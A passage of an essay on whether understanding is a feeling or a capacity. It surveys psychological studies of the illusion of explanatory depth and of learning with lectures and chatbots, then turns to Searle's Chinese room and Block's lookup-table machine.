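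*La psychologie de la pensée de l'école de Würzburg* argues that this quarrel obscured a second one about what psychology studies. On this reading, Bühler located mental phenomena in the relations a thinking person enters into, rather than inside consciousness. If so, his work gives less support to the view that understanding is an inner experience than his observers' reports suggest.

Edward Titchener, a former student of Wundt's, ran the laboratory at Cornell University. He and his students trained observers to break their experiences down into the simplest parts they could find, and these observers reported images and sensations, including faint feelings of muscular tension. Titchener himself pictured the word "meaning" as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and soft. He suspected that the Würzburg observers had made what he called the stimulus error, describing what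 they were thinking about instead of the experience of thinking about it.

His opponents could reply that he had trained his observers to report only images and sensations. And an image of a scoop doesn't stand for meaning unless someone takes it that way, just as Wittgenstein's drawing of a cube doesn't determine how anyone will apply it.

The two sides disagreed about who supported them. James Angell noted in *Imageless Thought* (1911) that people often cited the English philosopher G. F. Stout in favour of thought without images. Yet Stout had written that every idea needs an image, just as every perception needs a sensation. In *The Schema of Introspection* (1912), Titchener admitted that "introspection" was a highly ambiguous word, and that what people used it for might be "wholly imaginary". He proposed reserving the word for methods that psychologists had actually used.

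Neither side won the dispute, and in 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson used it as an argument against introspection in general. He said that when physicists fail to repeat a result, they blame the apparatus or the conditions, whereas introspective psychologists blame the observer's poor training. Many American psychologists turned to studying behaviour, and for decades few of them asked what it was like to understand something.

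The observers at Würzburg and Cornell may really have had different experiences, or each group may have found what its teachers expected. But neither side doubted that the other's observers could understand sentences. Philosophers have since reopened the question, and they disagree in much the same way. Pitt finds thoughts in his own mind that are neither images nor sensations, while Prinz looks for such thoughts and finds only images, words and feelings.

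## People who felt they understood and were then tested

Karl Bühler read aphorisms to his observers in Würzburg and timed how long they took to say whether they understood them. Later psychologists also asked people whether they understood something, but then tested them. Their results are relevant to the weakest of the three claims about the feeling, that it is evidence of understanding.

### How a zip works

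Most adults have fastened thousands of zips, and many would say they know how a zip works. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which people had to explain how such things work.

They first taught people to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, the procedure then went like this:

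1. People rated how well they understood 48 items, including zips and can openers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next.
3. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowing the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.

After the second, third and fourth steps, they again rated how well they had understood the item at first. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) reports that the ratings dropped strongly each time, and that people were often shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

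The illusion didn't appear when people rated how well they knew a procedure, such as cooking pasta, and then described it. It was much weaker for facts, such as national capitals, and for film plots. So Rozenblit and Keil thought they had found something more specific than general overconfidence.

Keil suggests several reasons why devices are different. Someone looking at a zip can see much of how it works, and may mistake what she can see for what she knows. She may know that brakes stop a car and think she also knows how they do it. She also has little idea what a complete explanation would look like, whereas she can easily tell when pasta is cooked. And people seldom explain devices to each other, so they have few past failures to learn from.

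Part of the illusion seems to come from the wording of the question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people who say they understand zips mean that they know what zips do. They had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 objects and explain two, a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some students rated how well they understood the objects in general, and others how well they understood the physical workings. The more precise question eliminated the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zip. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes a similar point with the example of a man who is trying to pair his phone with a speaker and asks how it works, wanting instructions rather than an account of short-range radio waves.

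This matters if understanding is a capacity, because a man who can use a zip has a capacity, though not the one the experimenters asked about. He may even be able to free a stuck zip without being able to say what was wrong. For Ylikoski, controlling a thing, predicting what it will do and explaining it are different ways to show that one understands it. Rozenblit and Keil mainly tested explanation.

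In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device people had explained and also for the other five. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip then thought they knew less about helicopters. In a second experiment, with 327 people, some copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell about half as much. A third experiment had similar results with topics as different as zips, snow and trade with China. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis with six experiments, also reports that ratings fall for things people haven't explained.

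Failing to explain how a zip works doesn't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of helicopters. Perhaps one failure makes people doubt what they know more generally, or perhaps they were overconfident about everything from the start, in which case the illusion isn't special to explanations. Meyers and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with procedures, such as baking biscuits, to help decide between these possibilities. Their copying task also suggests that some of the fall in ratings in earlier experiments came from rating the same thing twice.

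There is a further problem. The first rating and the later ones are all reports by the same person, so a fall shows only that she changed her mind. To find out whether her first rating was too high, someone else has to look at her explanation. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, did this in three studies with 607 people, using judges who rated the explanations on the same seven-point scale. They found the illusion again for devices. (They mainly wanted to know whether power makes it worse, and power had only a small effect.)

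In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70 per cent of people said they could explain climate change, but only 41 per cent could then identify the correct definition and explanation from three options for each. So at least 29 per cent of the whole sample must have said they could explain it and then chosen wrongly, even though choosing from a list is easier than explaining.

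### Knowing which text one has understood

A reader may overestimate her understanding in general and still know which chapters she understood best. To measure this, psychologists have people read several texts, judge how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. They then compare the order of the judgements with the order of the scores.

A common measure is the gamma correlation, which compares the texts two at a time. A pair is concordant if the reader scored higher on the text she gave the higher rating, and discordant if she scored lower on it. Then

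gamma = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

Suppose a reader rates and is then tested on five texts:

| Text | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Her test score | 60 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 40 |

Five texts make ten pairs. She rated A above B and D but did worse on A than on either, and she rated C above D but did worse on C. In the other seven pairs, she did better on the text she rated higher, so gamma is (7 − 3) / (7 + 3) = 0.4. Gamma is 1 if the ratings put every pair in the right order, −1 if they put every pair in the wrong order, and 0 on average if the ratings are random.

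In 2020, researchers combined the results of many experiments in which people judged how well they had understood several texts and were then tested on them. For readers who had no special help, the average correlation between judgments and test scores was only 0.24. If we treat that as a gamma, readers scored higher on the text they felt they had understood better in about 62 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 for guessing. This translation is rough because some of the experiments used a different correlation. The feeling of having understood one text better than another is therefore only weak evidence of having done so.

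Gamma doesn't measure overconfidence. A reader who expected to score 95, 94, 93, 92 and 91, and actually scored 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, would have a perfect gamma of 1. Low gammas may also be partly due to the tests. If each text has only a few questions, luck will change the order of the scores, even for a reader whose judgements are perfect.

Readers judge their understanding more accurately if they wait a while after reading, summarise each text from memory, and only then rate how well they understood it. Right after reading, a text can seem clear because the reader still remembers the wording. To summarise it later, she has to reconstruct what it was about. Testing herself helps for the same reason.

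Readers' expectations about a test also affect how accurately they judge their own understanding. In *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, some readers expected a memory test and others didn't know what to expect. Both groups' judgements predicted their scores on memory questions better than their scores on questions that required inferences. The judgements of readers who expected a comprehension test better predicted their scores on the inference questions. This happened even when they learned what sort of test to expect only after reading. Those readers can't have read the text differently, so they must have based their judgements on something else.

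When a reader writes a summary and gets stuck halfway, she learns about her own understanding from her performance, much as her teacher would. Her judgement improves because it is no longer purely introspective, as Ryle would have expected. But the readers who learned about the test afterwards didn't have to perform a task before judging, so at least some of the improvement can come from asking oneself a better question.

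### The physics class that felt worse

Some Harvard students were like the student who left the lecture on inflation sure that she had understood it. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 149 introductory physics students into two groups to compare two ways of teaching.

In a class on static equilibrium, one group of students tried to solve problems together before the instructor showed them the solutions. The other group listened to a fluent lecture in which a different instructor solved the same problems while the students filled in the answers. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Everyone received the same handouts and solutions, so the main difference was whether students had to struggle with the problems first.

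At the end of each class, the students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then answered 12 multiple-choice questions, written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials. Their scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student from an active class would do better than about two thirds of those who had heard the lecture.

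Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and all but one thought the lecture was more enjoyable and easier to follow. The students seem to have taken their own struggle as a sign that they weren't learning and the instructor's fluency as a sign that they were. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively also felt that they had learned more. In interviews, they explained effective teaching mainly as being clear, organised and smooth. Once the researchers accounted for students' opinions of the instructor's effectiveness, the method of teaching made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned.

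An earlier experiment separates fluency from learning more clearly. Some people watched a five-minute video of a fluent lecturer, and others watched a lecturer who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. The second group expected to remember less but remembered just as much.

The Harvard study compared methods of teaching, so it doesn't show that the students who felt they had learned most had learned least. Among students in the same class, the feeling may still have been some guide to how much they had learned, and it was a better guide for those who had known more physics beforehand. Saying "I learned a great deal" is also different from saying "I understand this", since a student who already understood fluids perfectly could truthfully say that she had learned nothing.

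But students who chose between the two methods by how much they felt they had learned would pick the one that taught them less. Deslauriers and colleagues advise instructors to give an exam or other assessment early in the course so that students can see what they have actually learned.

### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

A chatbot can remove the struggle even more thoroughly than a good lecturer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a study of about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI. All then took a test without help.

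| | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | about the same |

The students' impressions didn't match these results. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less. Those with the hints thought they had done significantly better on the test, but they hadn't.

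Unlike someone who has only listened to a lecture, these students had pages of correct answers to support their confidence. But they had produced those answers with the chatbot's help, so the answers didn't show what they could do alone, which is what the test measured. Newer models make fewer mistakes in mathematics than GPT-4, but students can copy their answers just as easily.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, a student could feel she understands a topic before asking a chatbot anything about it.

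Researchers have continued to find that using AI can impair learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors. Using the assistant did preserve learning when the programmers kept thinking for themselves. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, about students who use AI for mathematics. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, fears that the same "cognitive surrender" is happening in writing and science. These findings mostly concern what people could do afterwards. There is less evidence that people also misjudge what they have learned with AI, and it comes mainly from Bastani and colleagues.

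### Sudden insights are often right

So far, the feeling of understanding has been a poor guide to how people perform when tested, but most of these experiments measured a general sense of having understood something. The sudden click that B might have had when he saw how to continue the series is a better guide, at least with puzzles.

In *Getting a Grip on Insight* (Laukkonen and colleagues, 2021), people squeezed a handheld device to show how close they felt to solving a problem. A sudden hard squeeze marked an "aha!" moment. Solutions that came with such a moment were more likely to be correct, so the feeling was some evidence that an answer was right before anyone had checked it.

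It makes sense that puzzle solutions that come with a click of insight are right more often than those that don't. The right answer usually fits all the clues at once, and a person may notice that it fits before she can say why. Guessing could also explain some of the difference. Someone who has no insight before time runs out may put down a guess, which lowers the accuracy of the solutions without a click.

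The feeling of insight can also mislead. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) gave people statements in which one word was an anagram to solve. If solving it gave them an "aha!" moment, they were more inclined to think the whole statement was true, even when it was false. The feeling was accurate about the anagram, which they had solved correctly, but solving it gave them no evidence that the statement was true.

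The physics students may have made a similar mistake. The lecture was easy to follow, and they took this as a sign that they could solve the problems. In both cases something real caused the feeling, but people misidentified the cause.

### Trout, de Regt and Grimm

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is so unreliable that philosophers should give up the notion of understanding. He relied on evidence that people are overconfident in general. Ylikoski objects that Trout cited no studies of explanation, and that other psychologists have disputed the evidence for general overconfidence. Ylikoski says Keil's experiments don't depend on that evidence, because they show a specific error about explanations. But Meyers and colleagues found that people's ratings of their understanding fall even for things they haven't explained, which makes it less clear that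 this error can be separated from general overconfidence.

Even if the feeling were worthless, Trout's conclusion would follow only if understanding had to be the feeling or depend on it. A bad thermometer is no reason to stop believing in temperature. Henk de Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, so he can accept all of these results and keep the notion of understanding.

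The experiments give good support to his claim that the feeling isn't sufficient for understanding, since many people felt they understood things and then couldn't explain them. They give less support to his claim that the feeling isn't necessary. The physics students felt they had learned less after the active classes, but they still felt they had learned something. To show that the feeling isn't necessary, an experimenter would have to find people who perform well and report no such feeling.

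Stephen Grimm takes a more favourable view of the feeling. He agrees that it is fallible, but thinks it is more reliable when a person's background beliefs are more accurate. When an experienced mechanic suddenly feels that he sees why an engine is stalling, he is probably right, because most of his beliefs about engines are true. A conspiracy theorist may have the same feeling, and his theory may fit everything else he believes, but too much of that is false. Grimm's view fits the finding that feelings of understanding matched scores better among the students who already knew more physics.

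Grimm's view seems closer to the evidence than Trout's, but it is hard to apply to oneself. A beginner can't tell by introspection whether her background beliefs are good enough to make her feeling of understanding trustworthy, and the conspiracy theorist is sure that his are. Both would have to test some of those beliefs, and then they would no longer be relying on the feeling.

Ylikoski also points out that an unreliable feeling can be useful. It signals when to stop looking for more information, and without something like it a person could keep reading about zips indefinitely. If the signal comes too early, it does no harm to someone who only wants to fasten a coat, but it can harm a student who is revising the night before an exam.

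A defender of conscious understanding can accept all of this too, since these experiments all measured understanding by performance. They show how well the feeling predicts a capacity, but they can't show by themselves whether understanding is that capacity or the feeling. Even if every reader's gamma had been 1, the feeling would only have been as good a sign as the blue flash of Putnam's mathematician. The defender can also say that the experiments measured confidence, and that the people who failed were confident without any real awareness of how a zip works.

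Rozenblit and Keil's volunteers seem to have agreed with Ryle. After failing to explain how a zip works, they lowered their ratings of how well they had understood it in the first place, rather than saying that they had understood it until they were asked. But the experimenters had first taught them a scale on which deep understanding meant knowing the mechanism in detail, so their answers may partly reflect that definition.

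## The man in the Chinese room

Many people who said they understood zips or physics did badly when tested. In the Chinese room, the best-known thought experiment about machines and understanding, a man does perfectly on the test but says he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

### An oral examination on a sonnet

The test in that thought experiment is a version of Turing's imitation game. When Turing (1950) proposed the game, he discussed an objection from a lecture the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had given the year before. Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He thought a machine could easily signal pleasure or grief but could not feel them.

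Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. People usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" rather than argue about this forever.

Turing also pointed out that oral examiners already use something like his game to find out whether a candidate really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's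 day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to Christmas, the machine answers that people mean a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance".

The argument about other minds is the weaker of the two. Jefferson could believe that other people have feelings because they behave as he does and have brains like his, and doubt that a machine has them because it shares only his behavior. The oral examination is harder to dismiss, because examiners do judge whether a candidate understands a poem by changing a word and asking what goes wrong, without asking what the candidate felt. But they already assume that the candidate is conscious. Jefferson could reply that the examination shows whether a conscious being understands a particular sonnet, and wasn't designed to show whether something can understand anything at all.

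### What the man finds obvious

The American philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could pass such an examination and understand nothing. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) starts from a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, and the program could give the same answer. Searle wanted to refute the claim that such a program literally understands the story.

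Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. The rules tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script" (background information, for example about restaurants), the second a "story", the third "questions" and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way.

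Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, considers a bare version of the argument:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs it.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle concludes that nothing understands *just* because it runs a certain program. This doesn't imply that no machine can understand, and he thinks brains are machines that do.

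The third step matters most here. Searle says it is "quite obvious" to him that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories. Most people who hear about the room agree, though they may have different reasons for agreeing.

One possible reason is introspection. The man compares what it is like to read the English stories with what it is like to shuffle the Chinese symbols, and he finds no understanding in the second case. Searle's method supports this reading, because he says that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked on the theory's principles.

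Hauser, who thinks computers already have some mental states, objects to the inference from "it seems to me that I don't understand" to "I don't understand", since the man might understand Chinese unconsciously. Normally, when someone knows no Chinese, both he and the people around him can tell. In Searle's story the man's impression conflicts with everything the people outside can observe, and Searle sides with the man. According to Hauser, this assumes Descartes's view that thought is private experience and that each person has privileged access to his own. Behaviourists reject that view, and so do functionalists, who define mental states by what they do in a system and not by how they feel or what they are made of. The thought experiment is meant to refute both groups' theories, so Searle can't take Descartes's view for granted.

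Hauser mentions a real case from the Second World War, when members of the Women's Royal Naval Service helped decipher German naval messages by following procedures Turing had devised, without knowing what the work was for. Turing suggested that they were doing something intellectual without being aware of it. He may have been right, but deciphering a message isn't the same as understanding it. A woman who had helped decipher a report of a submarine's position couldn't have told anyone where the submarine was.

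Still, people can be wrong when they say they don't understand. Suppose a woman whose grandmother spoke Polish insists that she never learned any. At a family dinner someone asks for the salt in Polish, and she passes it without thinking. We would say that she understands a little Polish after all, because of what she did. So Hauser is right that the man's denial doesn't settle whether he understands Chinese.

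But the man in the room does nothing like passing the salt. Searle says the man doesn't know the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, so he couldn't translate the Chinese word for "hamburger" or pick out a hamburger when asked for one in Chinese. If a misprint in the rules made him answer that the customer had eaten the waiter, he wouldn't notice anything wrong. He can answer the questions only with the rulebook, much as some of the Turkish students could solve problems only with the chatbot.

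Someone who thinks understanding is a capacity can therefore agree with Searle about this man without mentioning feelings or relying on what the man says about himself. But Searle doesn't think capacities are enough for understanding, since he says that his adding machine has "calculating capacities" but no mental states.

### Memorising the program

Searle also describes a version in which the man memorises all the rules and Chinese symbols, does every step in his head and leaves the room. Searle says that the man still understands no Chinese. Searle added this version to answer critics who said that the man is only part of a larger system, but it is also a good test of the two reasons for agreeing with Searle.

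If we rely on introspection, nothing important has changed. The man has more in his memory than before, but he would still say the symbols mean nothing to him.

If we judge by what he can do, it is less clear whether he understands Chinese. The ability to answer questions now belongs to him, as a pianist's ability does after she has learned a piece by heart. He could pass a written version of Turing's examination on a Chinese poem. But if someone handed him a note in Chinese saying that his coat was on fire, he would work through the rules and write an alarmed reply without doing anything about the fire. He can connect Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, but not to anything else he knows or does. Putnam found much the same thing missing in a machine that does nothing with apples except talk about them.

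The burning coat is better evidence that the man doesn't understand Chinese than his inability to translate. A woman in Beijing who speaks only Chinese can't translate the word for "hamburger" into English either, but she can order a hamburger and complain if it is burned. We expect the man to translate only because he also speaks English, and people who understand two languages can usually say in one what they have read in the other.

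Hauser doubts that anyone could memorise and run such a program. A man who tried to do it in his head would almost certainly make mistakes and produce rubbish. Hauser also suspects that anyone who could do it would come to see what the symbols meant. He admits that practical impossibility doesn't refute an argument about what a program would suffice for in principle. But it is a reason to be less confident about the case, because we have never met anyone remotely like this man and can only guess what he would notice.

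We can also suppose that the rules tell him what to do. When he reads the note, he takes off his coat, and when someone asks for a hamburger in Chinese, he fetches one. Searle told one of his critics that a man whose rules told him to pass the salt whenever he saw a certain sign would soon guess what the sign meant. He would be starting to learn Chinese. That seems right, but then his introspective report would change as he became able to do more. To separate the report from the ability, we have to imagine a man who does everything a Chinese speaker does and still sincerely says that he doesn't understand a word. Someone who trusts introspection would believe him, but on the capacity view he would be wrong about himself, like the woman at the family dinner.

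Searle has said that his argument doesn't depend on an intuition of either kind. In a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes, Searle says the story is only a reminder of a conceptual truth, that manipulating the symbols of a language is different from understanding them. Some people certainly do the first without the second, such as Milton's daughters when they read Latin aloud. But we can't tell from the principle which people are merely manipulating symbols. Hauser complains that Searle sometimes uses the story to support the principle and sometimes uses the principle to defend the story. To explain why the man is like Milton's daughters, we have to mention either what he experiences or what he can't do.

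### Wilks, Harnad and Horgan on feeling

If Searle were relying on introspection, he might seem to think that understanding is a feeling. In Hauser's account of the exchange, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks took up this point in *Searle's straw men* (1982), citing Wittgenstein's argument that understanding and similar states "cannot consist in a feeling or experience". Searle replied in *The Chinese room revisited* (1982) that this was "just irrelevant to my views", because he had never claimed that "understanding" was the name of a feeling or experience.

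This is a fair account of the 1980 paper, in which Searle says that the man lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief about hamburgers has it, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular doesn't, even though a person feels the anxiety. So, on Searle's account, the man lacks more than a feeling.

His later work makes the denial harder to accept. Hauser quotes him as writing in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the mind consists of qualia, or conscious experiences, "right down to the ground". In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), Dennett discusses Searle's Connection Principle, which holds that any unconscious state that is about something must be one the person could in principle become conscious of. In 2010 Searle said the Chinese room had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford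 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this move from understanding to consciousness.

Searle can consistently say all this and still deny that understanding is a feeling. The Connection Principle allows that someone knows French while asleep, because he could consciously think of what the words mean when he wakes up. So the principle makes understanding depend on consciousness without requiring a feeling at the time. It also gives Searle an answer to Hauser's suggestion that the man in the room understands Chinese unconsciously. If the man could never bring the meanings to mind, then by this principle he doesn't understand them.

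But Searle has to defend the principle, and Dennett thinks its consequences are too hard to accept. It implies that linguists are not describing anything mental when they describe rules of grammar in the brain that speakers can never become aware of. Dennett also sees no good reason why only something that could become conscious can represent a thing in one way rather than another. Someone who already thinks that meaning depends on consciousness may accept the principle despite these objections, but the story of the room gives nobody else a reason to do so.

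Other writers say explicitly that the man lacks something felt. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defended Searle against several critics, connects understanding with conscious feeling and thinks that understanding also needs sensory contact with the world. Terence Horgan takes the story to show that thoughts can really be about things only if there is something it is like to have them.

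If Putnam's hypnotist gave the man in the room a strong feeling of understanding every symbol, the man would still have no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Harnad can accept this, because he doesn't think feeling is enough for understanding. Like other defenders of conscious understanding responding to Putnam, he and Horgan could also reply that the man still isn't aware of what the symbols mean.

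The different versions compare as follows:

| The man | Feels that he understands Chinese | Answers Chinese questions in Chinese | Acts on what he reads in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rulebook | No | With the book | No |
| With the rulebook, after hypnosis | Yes | With the book | No |
| With the program memorised | No | Yes | No |
| With memorised rules for acting as well | No | Yes | Yes |

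In Searle's original story, the man lacks both the feeling of understanding and most of the capacities, so the story can't show which of them understanding requires. Only the man in the last row has the capacities without the feeling. Harnad, Horgan and Hauser would disagree about whether he understands, and it isn't obvious that he understands nothing.

### Whose report counts

Searle's critics proposed that something other than the man might understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, the man is like one component of a computer. He doesn't understand the stories, but he is part of a whole system that does, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on.

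Searle found it ridiculous that a man and some bits of paper might together understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't. He also said that the systems reply would lead us to credit stomachs with understanding, since we can describe a stomach as processing information too. His main answer was to imagine that the man memorises everything. The system then contains nothing that isn't in the man, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system.

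That inference is doubtful. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, even if we couldn't solve them ourselves. In the same way, something inside the man might understand Chinese although he doesn't.

According to the virtual mind reply, running the program may create a new mind, which is neither the man nor the whole system. The philosopher David Cole asks us to imagine that the people outside send in personal questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would express somebody else's memories and opinions, not Searle's. If there is any understanding, it presumably belongs to that somebody, so we can't tell from Searle's ignorance of Chinese whether anyone understands the questions.

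One of Searle's first critics imagined asking in Chinese whether the person in the room understood Chinese. The answer would be "of course", but if we then asked the man in English, he would say no. Searle's argument uses only the second answer. That answer is good evidence about the man, but to use it as evidence about everything in the room, we would have to assume that his is the only mind there.

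The Chinese answer doesn't settle anything either, because the rules would produce it whether or not anyone understood. Similarly, a chatbot may deny that it understands because its makers trained it to. Searle makes a similar point when he compares the two supposed minds. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the *man* knows about the symbols, and Searle and his critics disagree about whether there is also someone who knows more.

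Cole turns the argument around in another thought experiment, in which each of his neurons is conscious and knows its own small job. None of them understands English, and they might find it absurd that together they could produce someone who does. They would be wrong, because Cole does. The physicist Roger Penrose is not persuaded by replies of this kind. He imagines a room as large as India, with its inhabitants carrying out the program, and finds it very implausible that their work would produce some disembodied understanding without affecting anyone's awareness.

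Penrose may be right. The systems and virtual mind replies don't show that anyone in the room understands Chinese, and their defenders would need some other reason to think so. But the replies do show that Searle needs more than the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese. On the capacity view, we would judge the supposed Chinese speaker by what it can do. In the original room it can discuss hamburgers but can't see or fetch one, so it is hardly better placed than Putnam's talking machine.

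### How we know and what we attribute

Searle's critics also repeated Turing's point about other people. They argued that we know only from our friends' behaviour that they understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, we should say that it understands too. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. Behaviour might be our only evidence of understanding without being understanding itself, just as an X-ray may be a doctor's only evidence of a fracture.

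He later used a similar distinction against philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein. According to *Do Brains Think?*, he accused them in 2007 of a subtler version of the behaviourists' mistake, which was to confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't count against the capacity view, which also separates a capacity from the performances that show it. A capacity theorist can reply to Searle that she attributes to her friends an ability to read, answer, explain and act on Chinese, including sentences they haven't yet seen or heard, and that their behaviour so far is her evidence for this ability.

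Searle's answer is harder to reconcile with his dismissal of the question about knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, which Hauser also wrote, argues that if we are attributing conscious experience, telling whether anyone else has it becomes a serious problem. People who want to know whether computers understand can't set that problem aside.

Searle attributes mental states to dogs partly because he can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He admits that if a robot behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he would stop believing this as soon as he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

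On the capacity view, learning that the robot runs a program needn't change anyone's mind about whether it understands, because it can still do everything it could do before. Learning that someone had written out all of today's answers in advance would matter, because the robot might then be unable to answer questions tomorrow.

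## The machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible answer, written in advance, to everything anyone could say to it. It would do as well as a person in any conversation up to a fixed length, but Block thinks it plainly has no mind. If he is right, being able to give all the right answers isn't enough for understanding. His machine is a problem for the view that understanding is a capacity, just as Putnam's hypnotised man is a problem for the view that it is a feeling.

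### How it works

Block begins *Psychologism and Behaviorism* by improving the view he wants to attack. Turing's test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and considers the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any remark. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, so something without it wouldn't understand anything either.

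The machine works like this:

1. Programmers list everything a person could type as an opening remark.
2. For each remark they write one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. After each reply they list everything the person could type next, write a reply to each of those remarks, and carry on until they have covered an hour of conversation.
4. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in this enormous tree and prints the reply stored there.

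The programmers also have to store pauses. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) points out that Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine with a man called Jones, who seems to be a chess genius because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. But Block thinks the machine would be just as stupid if the same table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, because all it does is find a matching entry.

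Block also imagines a robot whose eyes work like a film camera and produce pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of these pictures are possible in an hour, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each. This robot would pick out the ripe apples and pay for them. We therefore can't dismiss the example by saying that the machine only talks, as we could with Putnam's machine that discusses apples.

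### How big it would have to be

Suppose the person uses only the 26 letters and the space, and types 1,000 characters in all, which is fewer than 200 words. There are 27 possibilities for each character, so the number of possible inputs is

27^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^1431

The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The machine's own words don't increase the number of inputs, because each reply depends only on what the person has typed so far. Most of the inputs are gibberish, but people can reply sensibly to gibberish ("Are you all right?"), so the machine needs entries for those too.

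Leaving out the gibberish wouldn't make the machine possible. Block assumes there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's test contains about 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations.

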